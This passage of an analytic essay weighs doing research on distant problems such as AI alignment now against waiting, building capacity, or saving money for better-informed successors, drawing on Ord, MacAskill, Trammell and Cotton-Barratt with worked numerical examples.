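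The threshold varies widely with the assumed rate of progress, even for a well-measured technology. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) applied the reasoning to training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. They concluded that developers were unlikely to run one for more than 14 or 15 months, because a run that started later with better hardware and algorithms would overtake it. With improvements in hardware alone, the limit is 3.55 years. Adding better software lowers it to 1.22 years, and adding rising investment lowers it to two and a half months. A commenter on the paper asked why companies wouldn't simply move a partly trained model to new hardware, which is again the objection about changing tools.

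The calculation also leaves out what people learn by doing the work. Mollick's team spent years on software toolkits for teaching games, and then found that prompts to an AI model could do much of what the software did. He wrote that they could have waited, but also that they could never have built the AI versions without first learning to make the games themselves. Similarly, a commenter on Centauri Dreams ran a computation for a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982, and decades later his $400 home computer could have done it in under two hours. But if he hadn't written and tested the code in 1982, he would have learned nothing from it then.

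He also pointed out that if everyone waited for faster computers, nobody would buy the slow ones, and the sales that pay for the faster ones would disappear. One researcher can safely ignore this, since her purchases hardly affect the industry, but a field that is the main user of its tools can't. Millis (2011), in *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*, argues that the trap affects only people who want to reach the destination first, and that those who want to stimulate new technology should launch soon and often.

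The formula gives no credit for partial results. That suits a starship, which achieves little by getting halfway to Barnard's Star, but half a research project may be useful. Until about month 28, somebody who starts the 48-month project today and keeps using today's tools is ahead of the person who waits. If people might need the partial results before then, starting early is better, even though the person who waits finishes first.

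Finally, a project that is put off may never be done. Another commenter on Centauri Dreams suspected that if NASA had waited for better technology to send people to the Moon, politics might have prevented it from ever doing so. The risk grows with the wait. Someone who puts a project off for 18 months can probably rely on herself to return to it, but over forty years she is relying on strangers who may have other priorities. Delaying Project Uranus saves four and a half years of work. If there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody ever takes it up, and the result matters a great deal, that saving may not be worth the risk.

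### A small trial first

Besides starting now or waiting, one can run a small pilot and decide afterwards whether to commit fully. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models these three options for firms adopting AI, not for research. Tewari works for an investment firm that focuses on AI, and he chose the model's numbers for illustration instead of estimating them from data.

In the model, the firm's income from AI is its own capability multiplied by the quality of the available tools. The firm starts with a capability of 0.8 and tools of quality 1, and full adoption costs 2. A pilot costs 0.12 and earns nothing, but it raises the firm's capability to 1.2. Adoption in the next period then pays once the tools reach a quality of 1.67, compared with 2.5 if the firm simply waits.

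A firm that adopts fully today earns income at once, but its installed system may miss most of the later improvement. Suppose the firm expects tools of quality 1.8 next period, with some uncertainty, and an early system would capture only a fifth of the gain. Then full adoption is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and a pilot 0.117. If the expected quality rises to 2.4, the pilot is worth 0.726, against 0.160 for waiting and 0.016 for full adoption. Faster progress makes the pilot more attractive here because the firm's capability multiplies the quality of the tools. But if an early system could capture four-fifths of the improvement, much as a project can sometimes change tools halfway, full adoption would be the best choice at an expected quality of 1.8, worth 0.358.

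When the firm is less certain how good the tools will be, but expects the same quality on average, waiting and piloting both become more valuable. Either way, the firm can decline to adopt the tools if they turn out badly and still profit if they turn out well. A pilot beats waiting only when the expected gain from what the firm learns exceeds the pilot's cost. If the firm learns only the quirks of one model's interface, it gains almost nothing once that model is out of date.

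The same reasoning applies fairly well to research, because a researcher can run a trial during the wait. Suppose our researcher spends two of her 18 months on a small version of the 48-month project, and learns how to do the whole thing with a sixth less work. She still starts the main work in month 18, but it takes her a little over 14 months instead of 17, so she finishes around month 32 instead of 35. The trial took two months of work and saved almost three. Tewari assumes that the firm knows in advance how much a pilot will teach it. In research, she may also learn from a trial that the project isn't worth doing, which could save far more work.

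The lessons have to remain useful with later tools. In *Some Thoughts on AI and Research*, Andrews (2026) advised his economics PhD students to experiment with AI now, since he doubted that anyone had worked out how best to use it. He thought this was good advice if AI progress levels off or if AI remains weak at some things, such as choosing problems. But he expected the skills students acquire now to be worth little if AI becomes better than people at every intellectual task.

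## Early work that keeps its value

A student who learns something of lasting use gains more by learning it early, because she has longer to use it. In his essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord gave this as one of four reasons to do some work early despite nearsightedness. The other three are that early work can put a field on a better course, increase the labour available later, or begin a series of steps that must be done one after another.

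### Changing course

If a field is heading in the wrong direction, an earlier correction prevents more misdirected work. Ord imagined a movement that trains many specialists in one risk when it should be training people who could work on any of several. The longer the movement does this, the more people it has to retrain. He considered his own essay an example of course setting, since he wrote it to change how others would spend the coming decades.

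People who choose a field's direction early understand the problem less well than those who choose later, but their choice can still be worth more because it affects more years of work. Suppose a field of 50 people has a deadline in 30 years, and a study of its priorities would double everyone's productivity if it found the right direction and change nothing if it didn't. A study that ends after one year has a 0.3 chance of being right, and one that ends after 25 years has a 0.9 chance. On average, the early study doubles the productivity of 0.3 × 29 × 50 = 435 researcher-years, and the late one 0.9 × 5 × 50 = 225.

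But if the field has only 5 people for the first 25 years and 50 after that, the early study improves 0.3 × (24 × 5 + 5 × 50) = 111 researcher-years, while the late study still improves 225. Setting a field's course early is therefore most useful when the field already does a lot of work, or when its first members' choices will largely determine what later members do.

### Lasting improvements

Ord uses "self-improvement" to mean any lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do, provided it needs little upkeep. His examples include education, better time management and political influence. Suppose a year of training makes a researcher 10 per cent more productive. If the deadline is 30 years away, she gives up one year and gains a tenth of the other 29, or 2.9 years of work. If it is ten years away, she gains only 0.9 of a year, less than the year the training took.

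Ord thought it particularly important for organisations to lower their risk of collapse. An organisation with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year has a 21 per cent chance of lasting 30 years. If it cuts the annual risk to 2 per cent straight away, its chance of lasting 30 years rises to 55 per cent. If it waits 20 years to make the same cut, the chance, as seen from today, rises only to 29 per cent.

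Some of these improvements take so long that they have to start before the danger is obvious. 80,000 Hours' *Even if we can't lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something* imagines a memo in 2050 warning that smarter-than-human AI is five years away. By then it would be too late to start training policy experts, building contacts and credibility in government, or setting up teams that work well together. Someone who began training in 2026 would have had 24 years to prepare.

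80,000 Hours accepts that hardly anyone could have acted directly on nuclear weapons in the 1920s, but argues that people could have improved international relations, controls on weapons, and decision-making in governments and armies. The argument is plausible, but 80,000 Hours gives no example of an institution from the 1920s that later made nuclear weapons less dangerous. Szilárd's case slightly supports the general point, since his years of thinking about chain reactions had prepared him for the discovery of fission.

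### More people later

Ord thought that an early hour of movement building, which means persuading others to join a cause, "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" of later labour. That ratio is easy to reach in theory. If it takes 400 hours to recruit someone who then works on the problem for 20 years at 2,000 hours a year, each hour of recruiting produces a hundred hours of work. But if she would have joined five years later anyway, recruiting her added only five years of work, or 25 hours for each hour of recruiting.

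Recruits can also recruit others. If a movement grows by 15 per cent a year, one extra member today becomes ten after about 16 years and a hundred after 33. This growth eventually stops, because the movement runs out of people who are easy to interest. Suppose a movement would level off at 10,000 members in year 20. If an early push puts it a year ahead, it levels off in year 19 instead, and still has 10,000 members at a deadline in year 30. The push gains some extra work along the way, but far less than a hundredfold return. Ord also warned that fast growth might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

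Ord gives examples from his own life in *Broad Timelines*. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. He thinks that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone, though some of them would have given money anyway. When he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These cases show that early efforts can grow enormously, but not how often they do, because Ord picked projects that succeeded.

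Capacity-building work can also come too late. A book takes about five years to have much effect, including the time to plan, write, publish and read it. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book about it keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. If someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the risk that transformative AI arrives first.

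### Ten times as much value

Ord gave no calculation for his guess that capacity-building work could be worth ten times as much if people did it early. Growth of 10 per cent a year would give roughly that gain over 25 years, the shorter end of the range he expected before human-level AI. His median date for human-level AI is now about twelve years away. Over that time, 10 per cent growth would give only a threefold gain, and a tenfold gain would require 21 per cent a year.

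Besides money, Ord listed political influence, earning potential and people who will speak up for a cause as general-purpose resources that resist nearsightedness. Even a specialist is partly flexible, because she can retrain. Suppose she has trained for one of ten equally promising approaches, only one of which will work. If she has ten years left when the right approach becomes clear, and needs two of them to retrain, she keeps on average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 of her value, compared with 0.1 if she could not retrain.

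Influence is less flexible than money. Ord notes that by 2035, different people may be governing the United States and different companies may be leading AI, so contacts made today may no longer be able to help. Money can also become less useful. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that with twenty more years, people working on AI safety could accumulate resources and still lack great opportunities to spend them, for instance because the field had become crowded.

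### Steps that must follow one another

Research sometimes requires steps that must be taken one after another, however many people work on it. The number of these steps is its serial depth. If a solution needs eight successive steps of three years each, the work takes 24 years. To meet a deadline in 30 years, somebody has to begin within six, however low the relevance factor is. A low relevance factor might be a reason to choose another problem altogether, but it isn't a reason to wait until year ten to start this one, because the solution would then arrive four years late.

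The six spare years also have to cover failed attempts. Suppose each three-year attempt at a step has a 0.8 chance of success, and people repeat a failed step until it works. If they start now, they have time for ten attempts and need eight successes, which gives them a 68 per cent chance of finishing on time. The chance falls to 44 per cent if they wait three years and to 17 per cent if they wait six. So when many steps must be done in order, it can be better to start well before the last possible date.

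Ord was less certain of this reason than of his other three. He didn't know how many years ahead the work had to begin, and the examples he knew from the business literature involved a couple of years at most. He also couldn't say how the benefit of an early start compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem. If the figure is two years, serial depth hardly matters for a problem whose deadline is thirty years away.

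Others think early work matters much more for AI alignment. In a toy model from *A note about differential technological development*, alignment needs 1,000 researcher-years. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, but the other 100 form four chains of 25 years that must each be done in order. If human-level AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer leaves too little time to finish the chains, even if all 900 years of parallel work get done in exchange.

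These figures are invented too. The main support for long chains is the model-maker's reading of the history of mathematics and physics, where progress often seemed to require a new generation with better concepts. A reader objected that theory is almost uniquely serial and that engineering is much easier to divide up, citing the speed of technological progress in wartime. Someone replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. On that view, large numbers of engineers could help only after someone found the right framework. Researchers also may not know which work is serial until they have done some of the parallel work.

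Trammell (2026), head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, studies the same limit in economic growth in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He gives the example of a robot factory, which could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers joined it, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. But he thinks that in the past this limit has usually held back progress less than shortages of people and equipment, because ways of dividing up research have improved fast enough. This fits Ord's doubt. Trammell expects the limit to matter more if AI produces a very large number of automated researchers, and he says that hardly anyone has studied how quickly it can rise.

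To judge how long the work will take, we need to know how fast people can take the steps as well as how many there are. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that unsafe AI probably needs less serial depth than safe AI, so faster economic growth might give the unsafe kind an advantage. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* answers that growth lets each researcher do more in her lifetime. One person can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done, which avoids the loss of knowledge when a new person takes over. If better tools halved the time each step takes in the example, the eight steps would take 12 years and people could wait 18 years before starting. This works only for steps that tools can shorten, and for alignment it may depend on whether AI systems can take over an agenda that people began.

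### If everybody waits

Later researchers will know more partly because earlier researchers worked on the problem. If everybody waits, some of the knowledge that the argument for delay relies on will never exist.

Some of the knowledge useful for solving a problem comes from people working on other things. Physicists discovered fission without trying to build a bomb, and the people who designed the transformer were not trying to make AI safe. A researcher can get this kind of knowledge by waiting. But other knowledge, such as that a promising method fails, comes only from trying to solve the problem.

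Suppose nobody can tell which of the ten approaches works without trying it, and each trial takes a researcher-year. If neighbouring sciences will reveal the answer before the deadline, n is 0.1, as before. If they will reveal nothing, each new trial, early or late, adds 0.1 to the chance that somebody finds the answer in time. In that case n is 1, as long as researchers publish their failures so that nobody repeats them.

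If neighbouring sciences will rule out five of the ten, a later trial has a 0.2 chance of success and n is 0.5. So to estimate n, we need to know not only that people will understand a problem better in twenty years, but also how much of that understanding would come if nobody worked on the problem.

A person deciding alone can easily overlook where the knowledge comes from. For its report *Investing to Give*, Founders Pledge, which advises donors, asked experts how the best opportunities to help the long-term future would change over ten years. Most thought the opportunities would improve most through "exogenous learning", which Founders Pledge defines as learning that happens regardless of what its imaginary donor gives. Many saw a meaningful chance that this learning would make the opportunities more than ten times as cost-effective. Founders Pledge warns that the survey has important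 limitations.

Learning that doesn't depend on Mary may still depend on other donors. If they pay for research while she waits, she benefits without funding it. If they all follow the same advice and wait too, the research doesn't happen, and the best opportunities in ten years may look much like today's. Similarly, one researcher may do better to wait when n is low, but a whole field may not, because the field's own work is part of what makes waiting worthwhile.

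*Who goes first?* (Wagner, 2018) models investors who can delay an investment to see how it turns out for others. When some investors know only moderately more than others, they invest less in total than would be efficient. Researchers who hope to learn from others' failures have the same reason to wait. But the model concerns investments with uncertain returns, so we can't use it to tell how large the loss would be in research.

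A reader of Ord's essay raised a practical version of this objection in 2014. He thought that people learn things from concrete research that they can't learn from abstract planning, and suggested trying something, seeing how it goes, and continuing with the most promising parts. He thought the effort wouldn't be wasted if people shared what they found and didn't spend too long on a narrow topic. This suits problems where researchers can learn something quickly from a small attempt, but it works less well when they can't find out whether their approach was right until the technology arrives.

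### Research done for its side effects

Ord agreed that some direct research should happen early. A study may show whether a risk is real, or which part of it deserves attention. It may give the subject enough academic credibility to attract many other scientists, and it may help a movement raise money and find members, because people lose interest in a cause that stays too abstract. The 2014 reader put the point about members more sharply, saying that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, and that talking about it instead attracts people who like to talk.

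Ord replied that these cases confirm his view. He wrote that if early direct research is worth doing, it is because of its effects on course setting, self-improvement and growth. One could object that this makes his view impossible to refute, because he can attribute the value of any early study to the people it attracted or the direction it set, and count it as capacity-building.

The reply has some content because it affects which studies people should choose. Suppose a researcher can either test whether a danger is real or develop a method that might become part of the solution. If Ord is right, she should usually run the test. If early results keep their value better than he thinks, the method may be the better choice. He would be wrong if solutions to distant problems often contained results from decades earlier that were worth about as much per hour of work as later ones. An early study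 that was useful only because it drew in other scientists would not count against him.

Research is also hard to separate from its side effects when each depends on the other. Suppose a year of early research contributes as much to the solution as 0.1 years of late work, and attracts people who later contribute the equivalent of 2 years. A year of recruiting attracts people who contribute the equivalent of 5. Recruiting adds more per year, but if nobody will join a field that has no research, all the recruiting depends on the first year of research. The 2014 reader thought that a field needed both, and that the direct value of research counted too, since somebody eventually has to do the work.

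Ord's essay contained one exception to his reply. If a solution has great serial depth, people should begin the research early because they need its results, whatever its effect on recruitment. Ord gave another exception in 2026. He wrote that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work on them more valuable now. He thinks this sometimes outweighs the chance that the work comes too late. Early direct research can therefore be a good choice even when n is low and the side effects are small.

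Ord had recommended spending the following decade mainly on building capacity. When the EA Forum featured his Global Priorities Project essay again twelve years later, it asked readers whether the movement should have put more into funding, influence, general expertise and community. One reader replied that the movement still had too few talented people and too little power for the problems it faced, and that it had several times diverted people and money from projects that were helping it grow. This is one person's impression, and to test Ord's advice properly, somebody would have to estimate what the people who did direct research in those years would have achieved by recruiting and training others instead.

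## Saving resources for better-informed successors

A donor who expects research on a distant problem to be worth more later can invest the money now and let better-informed people decide later how to spend it. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) makes a general case for doing so, based on what MacAskill calls influentialness, the good a person can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly at a given time instead of investing it. The relevance factor, n, is a similar measure, but it covers only research on one problem rather than every way of doing good.

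Influentialness depends on what people know. If a hunter-gatherer once had the chance to shape humanity's whole future but could not have known it, MacAskill would call that time pivotal but not influential. In his numerical example, a donor has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right way to spend her money, and a successor would have an 80 per cent chance. If the wrong choice achieves nothing, she should pass the money on even if she expects to lose up to a quarter of it on the way, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. With no investment return and a loss of 3 per cent a year, she could wait about nine years.

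### What people knew in 1600 and in 1970

MacAskill's evidence that successors will do better comes from history. His inductive argument runs as follows:

- People have become more influential over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have improved.
- Knowledge and opportunities will continue to improve.
- So the people to whom we can pass resources will probably be more influential than we are.

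MacAskill concludes that an educated European in 1600 should have left his money to us. Such a person believed that witches could summon storms, that piles of straw produced mice, and that slavery was natural. He didn't know that asteroids and supervolcanoes threatened humanity, and could have done nothing about them. MacAskill allows one possible exception, since somebody in 1600 might have shaped lasting values through religious institutions.

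He admits that the comparison with 1920 or 1970 is less clear, because people could already foresee some dangers from new technology. But scientists didn't work out the idea of nuclear winter until the 1980s. Population ethics, which asks how to value the lives of people who may or may not exist, didn't become a serious field until after 1984.

*Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to...*, a podcast interview by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), includes the objection that a donor in the 1950s or 1960s could have worked on preventing nuclear war or eradicating smallpox, and might have spent her money very well. Trammell replied that we choose these examples with hindsight, and that a donor at the time couldn't tell which of her contemporaries later generations would admire. He granted that there were arguments on both sides. This doubt matters here because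 the strongest evidence is about centuries, and someone considering a twenty-year wait needs evidence about decades.

The premise about the future has a different weakness. MacAskill lists questions that later people may answer, such as how AI and synthetic biology will develop and how likely civilisation is to recover from a disaster. Knowledge of this kind will probably grow, but opportunities to use it may not, because some problems have deadlines after which knowing how to solve them is worth little.

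Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticises the inductive argument and finds MacAskill's definition of influentialness ambiguous. He also criticises MacAskill's second argument, that we are very unlikely to be among the most influential of all the people who will ever live. A donor can largely ignore this argument, because she only has to compare herself with people her money can reach.

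None of this implies that people should save for ever. MacAskill expects learning to slow down eventually, and each generation that waits has less of the future left to influence.

### The condition for waiting

A saved dollar earns a return, r, after inflation. It also achieves more as people learn how to spend it, by k a year. Against this, there is a yearly risk, l, that the money never serves its purpose, and good opportunities become scarcer or more expensive by o a year. Waiting another year is worthwhile if

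r + k > l + o.

Suppose the return is 5 per cent, the gain in knowledge 2 per cent, the risk of loss 3 per cent and the decline in opportunities 3 per cent. Waiting then gains 1 per cent a year, or about 22 per cent over 20 years. (Adding the rates is an approximation. Multiplying the yearly factors gives 17 per cent.) The table shows the effect of changing one term. The last column gives the value of a dollar spent after 20 years, relative to one spent now.

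| Assumption | r | k | l | o | Net gain per year | Value after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 5% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 1% | 1.22 |
| Lower return | 3% | 2% | 3% | 3% | −1% | 0.82 |
| No gain in knowledge | 5% | 0% | 3% | 3% | −1% | 0.82 |
| Safer fund | 5% | 2% | 0.5% | 3% | 3.5% | 1.99 |
| Opportunities vanish quickly | 5% | 2% | 3% | 10% | −6% | 0.29 |
| Severe shortfall | 5% | 12% | 3% | 3% | 11% | 8.06 |

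A change of two percentage points in any term is enough to turn a gain into a loss, and nobody knows these terms that precisely. The last row shows how much the result depends on n. If the deadline is 20 years away, an n of 0.67 corresponds to a gain in knowledge of 2 per cent a year, and an n of 0.1 to about 12 per cent a year. The higher rate makes a strong case for saving unless the other terms are much worse than these.

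The return is the easiest term to measure, but people can still overestimate it. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that American shares had returned over 7 per cent a year for a century. Wiblin pointed out that such figures leave out stock markets where investors lost everything, like Russia's, and Trammell said he used lower returns in his own examples for this reason. Rising pay for researchers, which belongs in o, also reduces what the return can buy. At 5 per cent, money grows 2.7-fold in 20 years, but if pay rises by 2 per cent a year, it buys only 1.8 times as much research.

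There is a little evidence on k and o for global poverty. Trammell noted that the charity evaluator GiveWell once estimated that its top charity could save a life for about $3,400, and later recommended another that could do so for about $2,000. There is almost no such evidence for distant risks. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which argues for saving, admits that there is no simple model or empirical finding about how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

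Trammell argued that uncertainty about investment returns favours saving. If returns are equally likely to be 0 or 10 per cent a year, a dollar grows on average to $3.86 in 20 years, compared with $2.65 at a certain 5 per cent. But most of that average comes from cases where the donor ends up very rich and another dollar probably achieves less. The advantage disappears if the value of spending is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending adds the same value.

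### How much to spend each year

The condition applies to one dollar at a time. A donor with a large fund also faces diminishing returns within each year, so she may do best to spend some of it now even when waiting is worthwhile for the rest. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives the standard formula for a household that lives off its savings, which also fits a donor who is the only funder of a cause. The best share of the fund to spend each year is

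α = (rγ − r + δ)/γ.

Here γ measures how quickly returns diminish, and equals 1 when returns are logarithmic. δ is the rate at which the value of later spending falls. For a donor who values benefits equally whenever they occur, we can set δ to l + o − k, which is 4 per cent with the original figures.

If returns are logarithmic, the formula reduces to α = δ. She spends 4 per cent of the fund a year, and since the fund earns 5 per cent, it grows by 1 per cent. If the risk of loss rises from 3 to 5 per cent, she spends 6 per cent a year and the fund shrinks by 1 per cent. So a change that reverses the answer for a single dollar has only a moderate effect on her spending. The effect is larger if returns diminish more slowly. With γ at 0.5, the same change raises her spending from 3 to 7 per cent. If α is zero or negative, there is no best plan, because she could always do better by waiting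 longer.

How much a donor should save also depends on other funders. In the simplest version of Trammell's model, a patient donor and an impatient one pay for the same public good. The impatient donor pays for everything at first, and the patient one spends nothing until later. From the patient donor's point of view, there is already too much early spending, so she gains nothing by adding to it. American foundations must pay out at least 5 per cent of their assets a year. Trammell finds that when a patient donor has only a tiny share of the total funds, being forced to spend at such a rate can be almost as bad for her as confiscation.

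This argument for saving depends on somebody else already paying for the work. It is much weaker for a distant problem that nobody funds, where the first dollars may buy the most valuable research.

### Money that never serves its purpose

Whoever controls a fund may change its aims, and governments or heirs may take it. Trammell looked briefly at institutions from the past thousand years that had clear values and were meant to last, and very tentatively estimated the combined risk at half a per cent a year. At that rate, a fund has a 10 per cent chance of failing within 20 years. At the 3 per cent in the example, the chance is 46 per cent.

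Trammell's examples show several ways that long-term saving can fail. Benjamin Franklin left money for Boston and Philadelphia to invest for a few hundred years. As Trammell recalled it for Wiblin and colleagues, Philadelphia spent its share after about a century and Boston put its share into bonds with low returns. A man named Holdeen set up a trust to benefit his descendants in a thousand years, but his children sued, arguing among other things that the trust would take over the world, and got the money.

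Governments may be more likely to confiscate a fund as it grows. Islamic charitable endowments (waqfs) came to own more than a tenth of the economy in places such as Egypt and the Ottoman Empire before governments seized many of them. Trammell wasn't sure their size was the reason, since many small fortunes disappeared too. If it was, l rises as a fund grows, and assuming a constant rate makes long waits look better than they are. A fund for research needed within 20 years faces less of this risk because it would not have time to grow so large.

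A change in a fund's values is harder to count as a loss. MacAskill wants successors to spend the money partly because he expects them to understand morality better than we do, and some of what they learn will contradict the donor's views. A fund with rigid rules can't benefit from what they learn. The charity ScotsCare, for instance, has been helping poor Scots in London for about four centuries, although they may no longer be the people in London who most need help. But a fund with no rules may end up serving its trustees' interests. MacAskill has suggested a committee that replaces one member at a time, which might let the fund's aims change gradually.

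The risk of extinction before anyone spends the money is simpler to include. If that risk is 1 per cent a year and nobody can affect it, it adds one percentage point to l. The chance of extinction over 20 years is then 18 per cent. Many people feel that a risk this high should be enough reason to spend now. Trammell explains that they also assume money could reduce the risk. If it could, the reason to spend now would be the unusually good opportunity to reduce it, which may not last.

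### Opportunities that close

A steady yearly decline poorly describes an opportunity that ends on a particular date. Suppose a problem has a deadline in 20 years and nothing gets worse before then. With the other figures unchanged, a saved dollar gains 4 per cent a year until the deadline and is then worth nothing for that problem. The donor would like to spend shortly before the deadline, but may not know when it is.

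She also can't leave everything until the last year if the solution requires many steps that must be done in order. Trammell thought that diminishing returns would usually capture this effect, though he acknowledged that his model at the time didn't allow for it separately. That seems too optimistic for a solution that needs eight consecutive three-year steps, because money that arrives three years before the deadline can pay for only one of them.

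*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) recommends saving as one option for people who want to improve the long-term future. It proposes a fund that pays out when a good opportunity arises, such as in the period before the widespread use of advanced AI. If Ord's median date for transformative AI is right, such a fund has about twelve years to grow. Money invested at 5 per cent grows 1.8-fold in that time, compared with 17,000-fold over the 200 years that MacAskill uses to illustrate the power of saving.

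Trammell accepted that people who expect transformative AI soon have a brief but important opportunity to spend. AI might also make everyone so rich that later gifts are useless. But he thought AI could instead favour saving, by raising investment returns or helping institutions stay faithful to their aims. 80,000 Hours later gave part of an interview with MacAskill the heading "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history".

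A fund may also prove unnecessary because governments and others may pay in an emergency, as the EA Forum post *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* points out. Trammell similarly reasoned against spending patient donors' money on COVID-19 because governments were willing to pay for a crisis that would do most of its damage within a few years. He would keep the money for crises with unusually long-lasting effects, which other funders are more likely to neglect.

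### Why a researcher's years cannot wait

The EA Forum topic page *Patient altruism* treats when to give and when to work as separate questions. A donor who spends nothing this year still has the money next year, with interest, but a researcher who does nothing this year loses one of perhaps forty working years. Even if n is 0.1, a year of early research is worth more than a year of idleness.

She can still turn her time into something that lasts, for example by training other people or taking a better-paid job and saving part of her income. With the original figures, money saved for 20 years does 22 per cent more good than the same money spent now. The job is therefore better than doing the research herself only if she can save at least 82 per cent of what it would cost to hire someone equally good (1/1.22 = 0.82). A researcher with rare abilities may not be able to earn that much, or may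 find nobody equally good to hire.

Money also can't always buy what a problem needs at short notice. Trammell gave the example of the Cuban missile crisis, whose outcome depended on a few political leaders and hardly at all on anyone's wealth. Research faces a similar difficulty because specialists take years to train. If donors save everything, today's researchers will take other jobs, and twenty years later there may be too few people trained to do the work.

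## Comparing work on near and distant problems

Someone who decides to do research this year, instead of saving or training, still has to choose a problem. Cotton-Barratt's formula compares a near problem with a distant one using their relevance factors, their probabilities and the work other people will do on them. It depends on an assumption about how the chance of solving a problem grows as people do more work on it.

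### Logarithmic returns

Imagine that a problem has a fixed difficulty, D. People solve it once they have done D researcher-years of work, and get nothing before that. For a problem like nuclear fusion or AI alignment, nobody may know D even to within a factor of ten. One way to express this ignorance is to spread probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that D is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 100 and 1,000. If a is the lowest possible difficulty and b the highest, the chance of success with a total of x researcher-years is

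ln(x/a)/ln(b/a).

With six orders of magnitude between a and b, each tenfold increase in work adds a sixth, or about 17 percentage points, and each doubling adds about 5. Because these returns are logarithmic, going from 10 years of work to 20 adds as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

A single extra researcher-year adds a chance of about

1/(x ln(b/a)),

so its value is proportional to 1/x. Over six orders of magnitude, ln(b/a) is about 13.8. An extra year then adds 1 chance in 1,380 if the total is 100 years, and 1 in 13,800 if the total is 1,000.

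Here x is all the work people do by the deadline, including future work, because an extra year of work changes the outcome only if everyone else's work falls short of D by a year or less.

The range of possible difficulties matters even to someone who has a best guess. Suppose she thinks a problem needs about 1,200 researcher-years, and other people will do 1,000. Adding another 300 looks decisive. But if the difficulty could lie anywhere across six orders of magnitude, those 300 raise the chance of solving the problem by only 1.9 percentage points, or by 5.7 across two orders of magnitude. In the EA Forum post *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, finm (2024) worries that people overestimate their effect on AI problems in this way. Cotton-Barratt replied that a best guess can also make people too pessimistic. If the person in the example had guessed 5,000 researcher-years, the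 extra 300 would look useless, but across six orders of magnitude they would still add 1.9 points.

### The direct model

S stands for Cotton-Barratt's near problem, in which AI arrives within 20 years of 2015, and L for his distant one, in which it arrives in the five decades after that. In the simpler of his two models, which we can call the direct model, an extra unit of work on either problem X is worth

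v(X) = p(X) × n(X)/r(X),

and dividing one by the other gives

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

The probability that people will face the problem, p, includes the chance that they survive long enough to face it. The risk of an unrelated catastrophe in the meantime therefore lowers p(L), for the distant problem, more than p(S), for the near one. The relevance factor of work done now is n, and r is the total work that people will do on the problem by its deadline if it arises, with each year of work weighted by its relevance. The ratio of totals is r(L)/r(S), with L on top, because more work on a problem makes each extra unit less valuable.

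The formula leaves out ln(b/a), the width of the range of possible difficulties. Cotton-Barratt includes a term for it in his full model but expects it to matter little. If one problem's difficulty could span six orders of magnitude and the other's three, the ratio changes by a factor of two. In a separate essay, Cotton-Barratt writes the marginal chance of success as k/z, where z is the work done so far. Someone who expects an even chance of success by the time total research has grown a thousandfold has a k of about 0.07. Someone much more optimistic, who expects a two-thirds chance by the time it has grown a hundredfold, has a k of about 0.14, only twice as large.

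The difference can be larger if one of the problems may have no solution. If the near problem has a 0.9 chance of being solvable and the distant one has a 0.3 chance, the ratio shifts by another factor of three in favor of the near problem.

When r is uncertain, Cotton-Barratt recommends comparing the expected values of 1/r. For example, the distant problem might be equally likely to receive 100 or 10,000 researcher-years of work. An extra year would then be worth as much as if the total were certain to be 198, because most of its value comes from the case in which few people work on the problem. Using the average total of 5,050 would undervalue work on the distant problem about 25-fold.

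### The estimates from 2015

To see which kind of work the model favored, Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight estimated the ratio of probabilities after a discussion, and five estimated each of the other terms without discussion. The last column shows how much v(S)/v(L) changes when one term varies across its range and the others stay at their medians.

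| Term | Estimates | Median | v(S)/v(L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 | 2.6 to 26 |
| n(S)/n(L) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 1.1 to 6.6 |
| r(L)/r(S) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 | 0.5 to 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on S was worth about three times as much as one on L, even though L was more than four times as likely to arise. The main reason is that L was expected to receive ten times as much work. Without any difference in relevance, the ratio would still be 2.2.

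The result would reverse if n(S)/n(L) were below 0.45, but no estimate of that ratio is low enough to do this on its own. The lowest estimate of r(L)/r(S) does reverse it. One of the five researchers put n(S)/n(L) at 0.5, meaning that early work falls further short on the near problem than on the distant one. Nearsightedness implies the opposite, so that researcher either had an unusual view of the two problems or understood the question differently.

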